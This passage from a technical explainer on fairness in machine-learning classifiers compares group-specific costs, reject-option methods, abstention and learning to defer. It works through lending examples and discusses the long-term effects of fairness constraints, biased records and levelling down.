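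favoured group: [θ/(1 − θ)] / [θ/(1 − θ) + 1] = θ

If θ is 0.6, one kind of error costs 50% more than the other. If θ is 0.65, it costs 86% more, and the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.65. These are the thresholds that the lender in the earlier example reached with t = 0.15, and they again equalize the acceptance rates at 60%, with 57 expected errors. (In the original cost table, the rows are true outcomes and the columns are predictions. Anyone who reads it the other way round will give the disadvantaged group the higher threshold.)

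The method differs from group-specific costs mainly in its justification. Kamiran and colleagues assume that past decision-makers judged each person on merit, then added a fixed bonus for the favoured group and subtracted the same amount for the disadvantaged group. Such a bias changes only the decisions close to the boundary, so the method reverses those. Under this assumption, θ measures how biased the past decisions were. A designer can estimate this bias only from unbiased data or an expert's judgement. Without either, the designer tries different values of θ on validation data until the disparity is small enough, which is the same kind of search as for t.

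Kamiran and colleagues also say that the loss of accuracy is the smallest possible for a given θ. That is true for a given number of changed decisions, but not for a given reduction in disparity, because the method moves both thresholds by the same distance even if one group is much larger. Suppose there are 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and that in both groups each 0.01 of score around 0.5 contains 2% of the members. The lender wants to close a gap of 20 points:

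| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Loans lost in A | Loans gained in B | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 reject option | 0.55 | 0.45 | 80 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Most accurate thresholds | 0.52 | 0.42 | 32 | 32 | 3.2 |

The symmetrical band adds 56% more errors and takes loans away from more than twice as many people in group A. Later software, *RejectOptionClassification* in the AIF360 library of fairness methods, avoids this problem by searching for the band's centre as well as its width, so it can find thresholds such as 0.52 and 0.42. By default, it tries 100 centres and 50 widths and aims for a gap in acceptance rates of at most 5 percentage points. Defrance and colleagues found no statement in its documentation of whether it guarantees fairness or how it handles combinations of protected attributes.

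Kamiran and colleagues offer two variants. One replaces the score with a vote among several classifiers and changes the decision when they disagree. In its strictest form, a single favourable vote is enough for someone in the disadvantaged group, while someone in the favoured group needs a unanimous vote. The other variant takes an applicant whose classification is uncertain, finds the most similar people in the opposite group, and gives the applicant the outcome that most of them received. It changes fewer decisions, so it may need a wider band to reduce disparity by the same amount.

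All three versions require each person's group at decision time. Kamiran and colleagues write that the law forbids using protected attributes in learning and prediction, and they leave these attributes out of the classifier. But their rule then uses them to choose the outcome, which exposes an employer or lender to the same legal claims as any other group-specific threshold.

### Chow's rule

The rule for true abstention goes back to C. K. Chow, who published work on it in 1957 and 1970, initially for machines that read printed characters. Suppose that an error costs 1 and that leaving a case undecided costs c, for instance because a loan officer has to spend time on it. For an applicant with score p, the expected cost is 1 − p for accepting, p for refusing and c for abstaining. Abstaining is cheapest when

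c < p < 1 − c

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes, which is to abstain if the most likely class has a probability of at most 1 − c. With two classes, abstaining never beats picking the likelier one if c is 0.5 or more.

The two errors may also have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to abstain when even the best decision has a higher expected cost than abstaining. With a cost of c_R for abstaining, a lender should do so when

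c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP

In the German credit data, a false positive costs 5 and a false negative costs 1. If a review costs 0.6, the lender should refer applicants with scores between 0.6 and 0.88 for review. Without that option, it would refuse an applicant with a score of 0.7, at an expected cost of 0.7, which is more than the cost of a review.

With equal error costs and c = 0.35, the band runs from 0.35 to 0.65, as in the 2012 method with θ = 0.65, so the two methods select the same people. Chow's rule sends them all to a reviewer, while the 2012 method classifies them according to their group.

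A designer can also build the abstaining rule from two cost-sensitive classifiers, an approach that *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) develops. With two classes, the designer trains a strict classifier with a threshold of 0.65 and a lenient one with a threshold of 0.35, and the system decides only when they agree. A designer using group-specific costs would instead apply the strict classifier to group A and the lenient one to group B.

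Chow's rule doesn't need a different abstention band for each group. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023), the most accurate abstaining classifier uses the protected attribute only to estimate the label's probability. Biased records would distort that estimate.

### Coverage and selective risk

An abstaining classifier has two basic measures. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases:

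coverage = P(the classifier decides)

selective risk = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | the classifier decides)

Many organizations find it easier to choose a coverage than to assign a cost to abstaining, because they know how many reviewers they have. If they can review a quarter of all cases, they rank a sample of past cases by the classifier's confidence and set the cutoff so that the classifier decides the top 75%. Alternatively, they can set a maximum error rate and have the classifier decide as many cases as possible within it.

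The choice of band also depends on what the organization wants to improve. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, point out that credit scorers often care how well a model ranks applicants. Their method chooses the band that improves the ranking of the remaining applicants, and this band need not be centred on 0.5.

In the original lending example, abstaining between 0.35 and 0.65 means referring everyone with a score of 0.4, which is 20 people from group A and 30 from group B. Widening the band to between 0.25 and 0.75 adds everyone with a score of 0.7:

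| | No abstention | 0.4 referred | 0.4 and 0.7 referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, A and B | 100%, 100% | 80%, 70% | 50%, 50% |
| Error rate, both groups together | 25.5% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Error rate, A and B | 24%, 27% | 20%, 21% | 14%, 18% |
| Acceptance rate, A and B | 60%, 30% | 75%, 43% | 60%, 20% |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 53% | 92%, 74% | 87%, 53% |

All the rates after the first row cover only the people the classifier decides about. As the classifier abstains more, the error rate falls in both groups, but the gap in acceptance rates grows from 30 points to 32 and then 40. The gap in true positive rates shrinks from 27 points to 18 and then grows to 34.

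Selective risk can also make a classifier look better than it is, because it excludes everyone left undecided. If this lender's classifier decided only the 40 people with a score of 0.9, its error rate would be 10% and both groups' acceptance rates would be 100%, but staff would have to decide the other 80% of applicants.

### The reviewers' decisions

After referring the people with a score of 0.4, the lender has automatically accepted 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. What happens to the gap now depends entirely on the reviewers:

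| Reviewers' policy | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Expected errors, all 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 60 | 30 | 51 |
| Accept half of each group at random | 70 | 45 | 56 |
| Judge every case correctly | 68 | 42 | 31 |
| Accept group B and refuse group A | 60 | 60 | 57 |

Only the last policy closes the gap. Group B is 30 acceptances behind and has 30 people under review, so the reviewers would have to accept all 30 and nobody under review from group A, which is what the 2012 reject option does automatically.

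Reviewers who never made a mistake would still leave a gap of 26 points. They would do more for equality of opportunity, raising the true positive rate to 93% in group A and 81% in group B and cutting the gap between those rates from 27 points to 12. But they would need information that the score leaves out, for example from recent payslips. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell which 12 of the 30 people from group B will repay.

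### Why abstaining can widen accuracy gaps

The scores in the lending example are calibrated in both groups, so the classifier's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied neural networks for which this was not true. They chose five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer, trained a standard network on each, and made it abstain more and more often:

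| Dataset | Size | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy for the worst group as abstentions increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| CivilComments | 448,000 texts | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| Waterbirds | 11,788 photographs | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | 156,848 X-rays | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other support device | Mixed |
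| MultiNLI | 412,349 sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have thought abstaining worked. On MultiNLI, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

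Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. If the network is confident in its wrong predictions for these patients, it won't abstain and refer them to a doctor.

Each group in this study, such as men with blond hair, combines a clue with a true answer. The accuracy for blond men is the share whom the network recognizes as blond, which is the true positive rate for men. The results therefore concern the kinds of gap that equalized odds forbids. Only some of the clues correspond to protected attributes, and the datasets were chosen because networks were known to rely on such clues, so the study doesn't show how often the problem occurs in lending or hiring.

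Jones and colleagues explain the results with a quantity called the margin. It equals the network's confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. For a predicted class with estimated probability p, the confidence is ½·log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a probability of 88%. With a confidence cutoff of τ, the network is right on cases with a margin above τ, wrong on those below −τ, and abstains on those in between. If F(τ) is the share of a group's margins below τ, its accuracy is

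(1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Suppose that the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but with different averages:

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy with a cutoff of 1 | Coverage with a cutoff of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 65% | 33% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

Abstaining removes the middle of each curve and leaves the two tails. If a group's average is above zero, the right-hand tail is larger and most of the remaining predictions are correct, but if the average is below zero, most are confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved that for a large family of symmetrical distributions, including the bell curve, raising the cutoff increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%. The worst-performing group on CelebA started below 50%.

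Even when abstaining helps both groups, it can help the group with higher accuracy more. Jones and colleagues compared the networks with a benchmark that had the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions at each cutoff but spread the abstentions among people without regard to group. The networks did substantially worse than this benchmark for the group with the lowest accuracy.

A classifier abstains first on its least confident predictions. To match the benchmark, enough of these first abstentions must fall on the worst group. In the table, the groups with 58% and 84% accuracy have error rates of 42% and 16%, a ratio of 2.6, so members of the less accurate group must be at least 2.6 times as likely as members of the other to receive one of the first abstentions. With these bell curves, they are only 1.6 times as likely.

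### Making confidence equally reliable

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that narrows the gap before the network starts abstaining. They trained the network with group DRO, which minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. Accuracy in the worst group then rose consistently as the network abstained more, at about the same rate as in the benchmark, though small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

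Group DRO is closely related to group-specific costs. It gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and each group is a combination of an attribute and a true answer. The weights therefore act as separate costs for false positives and false negatives within each attribute group. Developers need group labels in their training data, but the finished network doesn't use them.

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* that if a classifier's confidence scores are calibrated by group, its accuracy and precision both rise in every group as it abstains more. With such scores, a cutoff removes the predictions most likely to be wrong, regardless of group.

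To bring a network closer to this condition, they train a separate predictor for each group on the same learned features. They penalize the features when the predictor for a person's own group does better than one for a randomly chosen group. The penalty disappears when knowing the group no longer helps predict the outcome. They tested the method on Adult and on versions of CelebA, CivilComments and CheXpert, and report that it reduced the disparities.

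The guarantee means that predictions for a group can't become less accurate, but the gap in error rates between groups can still grow. In the lending example, where the scores are perfectly calibrated by group, the gap is 3 points when the lender decides every case and 4 points with the wider band. The guarantee also doesn't cover true positive rates, and group B's rate falls from 74% to 53% when the lender widens the band.

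The same problem can arise when a model predicts amounts rather than classes. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted people's annual medical expenses and abstained from the most uncertain predictions. This reduced the errors for women, who were the majority in the data, but increased them for men.

Shah and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial population in which the majority group made up 90%. One feature made the majority's outcomes less predictable and the minority's more predictable. An uncertainty measure learned from the whole population mostly reflected the majority, so the model was least likely to abstain for the minority members whose outcomes were hardest to predict. When they left this feature out of the uncertainty measure, abstaining helped both groups, although the overall error rose slightly.

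*A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) sets an explicit limit on the share of decisions that may be wrong in each group, and leaves cases undecided where it can't meet the limit. Suppose the lender requires that at most 20% of the people it accepts default and at most 20% of those it refuses would have repaid, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60 | 20 |
| Refused | 20 | 40 |
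| Undecided | 20 | 40 |

The lender's decisions are now equally reliable in both groups, but twice as many people from group B as from group A have to wait for a reviewer. It also automatically accepts three times as many people from group A as from group B, up from twice as many when it decided every case.

### Equal acceptance rates among decided cases

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the designer fix each group's coverage and require equal acceptance rates among the people the classifier decides about. They proved that the most accurate rule under these constraints has a separate abstention band for each group, and that the bands can differ in centre and width.

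If the lender in the example wants a coverage of 75% in each group, its most accurate rule is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 with 0.9 and 5 with 0.7 | 10 with 0.9, 20 with 0.7 and 5 with 0.4 |
| Referred | 25 with 0.7 | 25 with 0.4 |
| Refused | 20 with 0.4 and 20 with 0.2 | 40 with 0.2 |
| Acceptance rate among decided cases | 47% | 47% |

The error rate among decided cases is 23%, compared with 28.5% for demographic parity without abstention and 25.5% for the most accurate classifier with no fairness requirement. Schreuder and Chzhen describe this as bypassing the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the comparison favours the abstaining classifier because it leaves out some of the hardest cases. If a classifier with no fairness requirement also abstained on a quarter of the cases, its error rate would be 20.7%, so parity still raises the error rate by 2.3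 percentage points.

The equality may also disappear during the review, because the lender has referred fairly good applicants from group A and doubtful ones from group B. If the reviewers apply the usual threshold of 0.5, they accept all 25 people from group A and none from group B, and the final acceptance rates are 60% and 35%. If they judge every case correctly, the final rates are about 53% and 45%. Schreuder and Chzhen acknowledge that their method assumes accurate and fair reviewers, and warn users not to overlook this.

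Their method works on top of any existing classifier, and the adjustment needs only people's features and groups, not their outcomes. They tested it on Adult and the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute and coverage between 80% and 99%. The method came close to the required acceptance rates and coverage. On Adult, moderate abstention was enough to match the original classifier's accuracy. On the German data, 1% abstention was enough, but with only 1,000 records the results varied much more from run to run.

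### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every abstention, even though a reviewer may be much better at some cases than at others. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed an alternative called learning to defer, in which the penalty depends on how the reviewer is likely to decide the case. The classifier learns where the reviewer is inaccurate or biased and can decide those cases itself.

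Suppose the lender's reviewers are wrong about 20% of the referred applicants from group A but 50% of those from group B, perhaps because they misunderstand an unfamiliar kind of work. The classifier would be wrong about 40% of either group:

| Who decides the people with a score of 0.4 | Expected errors, all 200 people |
|---|---|
| The classifier | 51 |
| The reviewers | 50 |
| The reviewers for group A, the classifier for group B | 47 |

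The last arrangement is the most accurate, but only people from group A get a human review, and the classifier refuses all 30 people from group B. Madras and colleagues therefore add a penalty for violating equalized odds, so that the system accounts for both the accuracy and the fairness of the final decisions.

Of the approaches to abstention described here, this one deals most directly with the reviewers' decisions. But it needs records of how the reviewers decide, and these go out of date when the reviewers change. As Schreuder and Chzhen point out, it also doesn't let the designer set the coverage directly, so the reviewers could receive more cases than they can handle. They add that the method has experimental support but no theoretical guarantee.

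### Withholding predictions that look unfair

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes IFAC, a classifier that abstains when a prediction looks unfair as well as when it is uncertain. To check for unfairness, IFAC first looks for groups whose predictions differ sharply from those of otherwise similar people, such as black women in their thirties who work in management and whom the model predicts to have low incomes. If a person belongs to such a group, IFAC then compares the ten most similar people from a reference group, such as white men, with the ten most similar from outside the reference group. It flags the prediction if the shares with a favourable outcome differ by more than 30 percentage points.

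What happens next also depends on the classifier's confidence:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Keep the prediction | Abstain |
| Flagged as unfair | Abstain | Reverse the prediction |

IFAC is therefore only partly an abstaining classifier. When it reverses a flagged prediction, it does much the same as the 2012 reject option, but only for people who fail both checks. The designer sets the coverage and the share of abstentions available for flagged predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, 150 of them flagged, and a coverage of 80%, which leaves 200 abstentions. If all 200 are available for flagged predictions first, reviewers see all 150. If only a quarter are available, reviewers see 50 of the flagged predictions and IFAC reverses the other 100.

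Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on census data about incomes, with groups defined by both race and sex, and on criminal cases from Wisconsin, where the task was to predict who would not reoffend. They compared it with ordinary abstention at the same coverage of 80%. These are the accuracies on decided cases:

| Model | Incomes: no abstention | Incomes: ordinary abstention | Incomes: IFAC | Reoffending: no abstention | Reoffending: ordinary abstention | Reoffending: IFAC |
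|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78% | 83% | 80% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Neural network | 80% | 86% | 83% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Boosted trees | 81% | 87% | 84% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

On the income data, IFAC gained about half as much accuracy as ordinary abstention but reduced the disparities between groups. With a random forest, ordinary abstention lowered the false negative rate for white men and raised it for the other groups, leaving a gap of 40 percentage points between white men and black women. Under IFAC, the largest gap between any two groups was 20 points. On the Wisconsin data, IFAC matched the accuracy of ordinary abstention but narrowed the gaps less. A stricter test for unfairness, which flagged more predictions, made the groups' rates nearly equal there.

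IFAC also gives reviewers the reason it withheld a prediction. Lenders and colleagues describe two black women in management whom the model had predicted to have low incomes, although most of the similar white men had high incomes. One of the women worked fewer hours than many of those men and had less education, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. The other matched them on both, so a reviewer might overrule it. Such an explanation is more useful than a bare score, but Lenders and colleagues did not test it on reviewers. Their results cover only the cases in which IFAC did not withhold its prediction, so they don't show whether the final outcomes would be fairer.

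### Legal exposure and overall comparison

A lender that uses the same band for everyone doesn't treat applicants differently by group, so ordinary abstention carries little risk of a disparate treatment claim. Its automatic decisions can still have a disparate impact, and so can the delay if one group waits for review more often. Under *Connecticut v. Teal*, if an automatic stage screens out one group, an employer can't defend it by having reviewers balance the final numbers. Reviewers who accept people because of their race would also commit disparate treatment, so the one policy that closed the gap in the example is no safer than a group-specific threshold.

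The fair variants carry more legal risk if they use the protected attribute at decision time. Under the rule that equalizes acceptance rates among decided cases, the lender accepts everyone from group B with a score of 0.7 but sends most people from group A with that score to a reviewer. IFAC compares people by race and sex and sometimes reverses a decision as a result. Methods that use group membership only in training, such as group DRO, raise the same unsettled legal questions as other group-blind classifiers trained for fairness.

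| | Group-specific costs | 2012 reject option | True abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of group data | In training, and also at decision time unless the classifier is group-blind | At decision time | None under Chow's rule; fair variants use it in training, at decision time or both |
| Share decided | All cases | All cases | Chosen by the designer; 75% in the lending example |
| Gap in acceptance rates | Can close it | Can close it | Can widen it among decided cases; the final gap depends on the reviewers |
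| Gaps in error rates | Can close the one the designer targets, but may widen others | Same as the equivalent costs | Can widen them, especially if confidence is less reliable in one group |
| Dependence on human reviewers | None | None | Complete for referred cases |
| Legal exposure in the US | High for race or sex at decision time; unsettled if used only in training | High for race or sex | Lower with one band for everyone, though disparate impact claims remain possible; higher if the band depends on race or sex |

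## Do shifted thresholds help the people they are meant to help?

A lower threshold gets more people from a disadvantaged group accepted, but acceptance isn't always a benefit. When the lender in the original example lowers group B's threshold to reach demographic parity, 30 more people get loans and 18 of them default.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what one round of lending does to borrowers' credit scores. Repaying a loan adds c₊ points and defaulting subtracts c₋, so the expected change for a borrower who repays with probability p is

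Δ(p) = p·c₊ − (1 − p)·c₋

Because a refusal changes nothing, the change in the group's average is the sum of the expected changes for everyone accepted, divided by the size of the group. The group improves if this is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative.

In their simulation, Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150. A loan then helps a borrower, on average, only if the probability of repayment is above 150/(75 + 150), or 2/3. In the lending example, the expected change is +52.5 points for someone with a probability of 0.9, +7.5 at 0.7 and −60 at 0.4. Group B's average changes as follows:

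| Accepted from B | Change in average credit score |
|---|---|
| 10 | +5.25 |
| 30 (single threshold of 0.5) | +6.75 |
| 41 | +0.15 |
| 48 (four-fifths of group A's rate) | −4.05 |
| 60 (demographic parity) | −11.25 |

Liu and colleagues' outcome curve plots the average change in a group's credit scores against the share of the group that receives loans. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, because each further loan goes to a riskier borrower. They assume that lenders have more to lose than borrowers, so any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected credit score. Under that assumption, a lender that only maximizes profit can't lower the group's average score, but it may stop lending well before the peak. A fairness requirement can move the lender closer to the peak or too far past it. Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equality of opportunity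 can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline.

Demographic parity is most likely to cause a decline when the disadvantaged group is small. The lender chooses the common acceptance rate that earns the most overall. This is close to the rate that would earn the most from the majority alone, so the minority's rate has to change more. Equality of opportunity often raises lending to the disadvantaged group by less, but it can also reduce it. Suppose that a poorer group has 20 people with a repayment probability of 0.9, 20 with 0.6 and 60 with 0.05, while a richer group has 50 with 0.9 and 50 with 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 accepts 40% of the poorer group and 50% of the richer one. But the true positive rate is 91% in the poorer group and 69% in the richer one, and the cheapest way to equalize these rates is to refuse 12 of the 20 people in the poorer group whose repayment probability is 0.6.

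Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with black borrowers making up 18% of the population and white borrowers 82%. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average credit score of black borrowers. Equality of opportunity had about the same effect as unconstrained lending and caused no decline. When a default cost ten times as much, neither criterion caused a decline. The lender then needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, rather than 80%, so it was refusing many more people whom a loan would have helped.

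The credit scores are real, but the result depends on the assumption that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If defaulting lowered it by only 75 points, demographic parity in the lending example would raise group B's average score by 7.5 points, which is still less than the 12-point rise under the single threshold.

Liu and colleagues also show that the case for fairness constraints is stronger if the lender underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays. If the 30 people with a score of 0.4 would actually repay 70% of the time, lending to them would raise group B's average by 9 points instead of lowering it by 11. They suggest that a lender that can predict such effects should drop parity and maximize the group's average credit score, within a limit on lost profit. In the lending example, the only people this lender would accept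 from group B are the 30 with repayment probabilities of 0.7 or 0.9.

### When borrowers come back

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies applicants who return to the same lender, and finds that a fairer rule can also be better for the lender. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5. The lender then breaks even on a first loan to someone with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If repaying raises that chance to 0.9, the lender can expect to earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on a second loan, and it can refuse anyone who defaulted on the first. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth about 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 more than refusing, a gain that a lender considering only the first loan would miss.

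They tested the idea on the same 2003 credit data, assuming that a repayment raises an applicant's credit score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150 and a refusal lowers it by 50. In one version, fairness meant reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group. The lender could cut the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 without changing the one for white applicants. After borrowers' scores had changed, for every rule that gave less weight to fairness, some fairer rule was better for the lender, the applicants or both, and worse for neither. In the other version, fairness meant equal refusal rates, so the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the sample. The lender's losses were then lowest when it gave no weight to fairness.

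These results measure fairness by refusals, so they don't show that the additional borrowers were better off. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender judged by ordinary misclassification costs can even score better by harming applicants. Refusing someone with a repayment probability of 0.5 counts as half an error on average. If the lender accepts this person, and they default and their repayment probability falls to 0.1, refusing them next time counts as only a tenth of an error. The lender's accuracy improves because the applicant has become less likely to repay. In an extreme simulation in which credit scores could only fall, accuracy rose for this reason as Black applicants' average repayment probability fell. When the lender's performance was measured by profits and losses instead, it did not improve.

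### People at the threshold

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) objects to equal error rates as a goal because error rates are averages over a whole group, including people nowhere near the threshold. Under the single threshold in the lending example, the true positive rate is 80% in group A and 53% in group B. If ten people who were certain to repay joined group B, its true positive rate would rise to 62%, although the lender would treat everyone else as before. If 100 people who were certain to default joined instead, group B's false positive rate would fall from 12% to 4%.

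Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A gap in error rates may reflect how risk is distributed within each group rather than how the lender judges people. Closing the gap usually means holding equally risky people to different standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. They argue that this often serves each group best because borrowers and their communities bear much of the cost of a default.

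In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single cutoff on that score was harsher on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour risk estimates that take sex into account. A separate cutoff for women on the original score could lead to the same decisions, so different thresholds don't always mean different standards, though they do if the scores are accurate for both groups.

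Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that different standards may be justified if the same error does more harm in one group, or if lending more to one group would improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. A lender could argue that a wrongful refusal hurts members of group B more because they have fewer other lenders. In the journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that formal fairness constraints typically lead to strongly Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that another policy would serve the competing goals better.

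The main reply is that a single threshold is only as fair as the scores it is applied to. Suppose that in one neighbourhood half the residents have a repayment probability of 0.7 and half have 0.1. A lender that looks only at the neighbourhood gives everyone a score of 0.4. The score is calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects everyone, including the residents with a probability of 0.7. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would accept these residents, but it would also accept everyone with a probability of 0.1. Data on individual incomes would help the residents who are likely to repay by distinguishing them from the others.

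Better inputs don't help if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor offence, and a model trained on arrests then overstates black defendants' risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, but they suggest predicting outcomes that are less open to this bias, such as arrests for violent crime.

### Can a fairness constraint undo biased records?

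In 2019, Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl showed that a fairness constraint can sometimes lead to the right classifier even when the records are badly biased. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In both groups, 50 have strong applications and repay 80% of the time, and 50 have weak ones and repay 20% of the time. The best rule is to accept the strong applicants in both groups. But someone has wrongly recorded 60% of group B's repayments as defaults, at random, so its strong applicants appear to repay only 32% of the time. Measured against these records, the options are:

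| Accept | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | True positive rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants in A only | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80%, 0% |
| Strong applicants in both groups | 20 | 38 | 58 | 80%, 80% |
| Nobody | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0%, 0% |

Ordinary training produces the first option, which refuses everyone in group B. Requiring equality of opportunity rules that out, and the second option, which is the best rule, then has the fewest errors. The constraint works because the repayments left in group B's records are a random sample of the true ones, so the true positive rate is the same in the biased records as in reality.

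Demographic parity is less reliable, as Blum and Stangl showed with their own example. If the records instead omitted half of group B's repayers at random, the best rule would still have a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. But it would appear to accept only 40% of group B, compared with 50% of group A, so a designer who enforced demographic parity would wrongly change the rule.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* gives the exact conditions for equality of opportunity to recover the best rule. Let r be group B's share of all applicants and δ the error rate of the best rule. The records keep a share β_p of group B's repayers and β_n of its defaulters, and wrongly mark a share ν of the remaining repayers as defaulters. Both of these must hold:

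(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)·β_p·(1 − 2ν) − δ·β_n] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)·β_n − δ·β_p·(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In the example, δ is 0.2, ν is 0.6 and nobody is missing, so the first condition becomes 0.6(1 − r) − 0.36r > 0, which holds only if group B makes up less than 62.5% of applicants. Above that share, refusing everyone in both groups produces fewer recorded errors than the best rule. Severe under-representation is less of a problem, since a group with few records has little influence on the rule. The constraint then extends to that group the rule that suits the other group.

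These conditions assume that the best rule's errors are spread evenly. For populations without a clear division into strong and weak applicants, the paper considers abstaining classifiers. Under Chow's rule, the best abstaining classifier makes no decision when the true probability is between δ and 1 − δ. If it satisfies equality of opportunity on the cases it decides, then under the same conditions a classifier trained on the biased records with that constraint makes the same decisions on those cases. With δ at 0.2, the trained classifier is right about everyone whose true probability is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, but it may still be wrong about the rest.

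Recovery can fail if the bias recurs. If someone again misrecords 60% of group B's remaining repayments in the example, only 16% of the original repayments are still recorded correctly. Accepting the strong applicants then produces about 65 recorded errors, while refusing everyone produces 58, so the constraint no longer helps.

A more basic limitation is that the best rule must already be fair. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, by Sharma and colleagues, shows what this requires if equality of opportunity must hold for every set of misclassification costs. If applicants differ in one feature that follows a bell curve among the repayers and among the defaulters of each group, the groups must have the same base rate, the same distance between repayers and defaulters relative to their spread, and the same ratio of the two spreads. The lending example fails the first condition,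 with base rates of 60% and 43%. A designer who believes that the true rates are equal and the records are wrong needs outside evidence, because the true rates can't be worked out from biased records.

### Levelling down and minimum rates

Some ways of reaching parity help nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for making a better-off group's results worse without improving another group's. The lender that reached demographic parity by refusing 20 excellent applicants from group A did this. Biswas, Barman and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, found a case on artificial data where a constraint meant to equalize the share of positive predictions that were wrong increased that share in both groups.

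Levelling down is easiest to recognize in medicine. Suppose a screening program detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. Raising the first group's threshold until its detection rate also falls to 80% would achieve equality of opportunity. But the program would then miss ten more cancers for every 100 patients with cancer in that group, without finding any more in the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace levelling down to measures that record only the gap between groups and ignore how well each group does. They argue that it harms people needlessly, shows unequal concern for the groups and wastes an opportunity to help the disadvantaged. Their objection doesn't apply to every loss to the better-off group. If a lender has money for only 60 loans, refusing someone from group A may be the only way to accept someone from group B.

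As an alternative, they propose minimum-rate constraints, which require every group to reach a set rate but allow the groups' rates to differ. In the screening example, a minimum detection rate of 85% would lower the second group's threshold and leave the first group's unchanged. The designer raises the cost of a false negative for any group below the minimum until that group reaches it, and leaves the other groups' costs as they are.

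A minimum acceptance rate of 30% would require the lender that levelled down to lend to the 20 people in group B with a score of 0.7. This would cost the lender more than refusing people from group A, but those 20 people would gain loans. Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, the loans would also raise their credit scores by 7.5 points on average.

A minimum rate still has to be set at a sensible level. If the lender with equal costs had to accept 60% of each group, it would make the same loans as under demographic parity, and group B's average credit score would fall by the same 11 points. A minimum true positive rate is safer in cancer screening, where extra positive results lead to more cancers being found but also more false alarms. If the groups are races or sexes, a lender that enforces the minimum with separate thresholds faces the usual legal objections.

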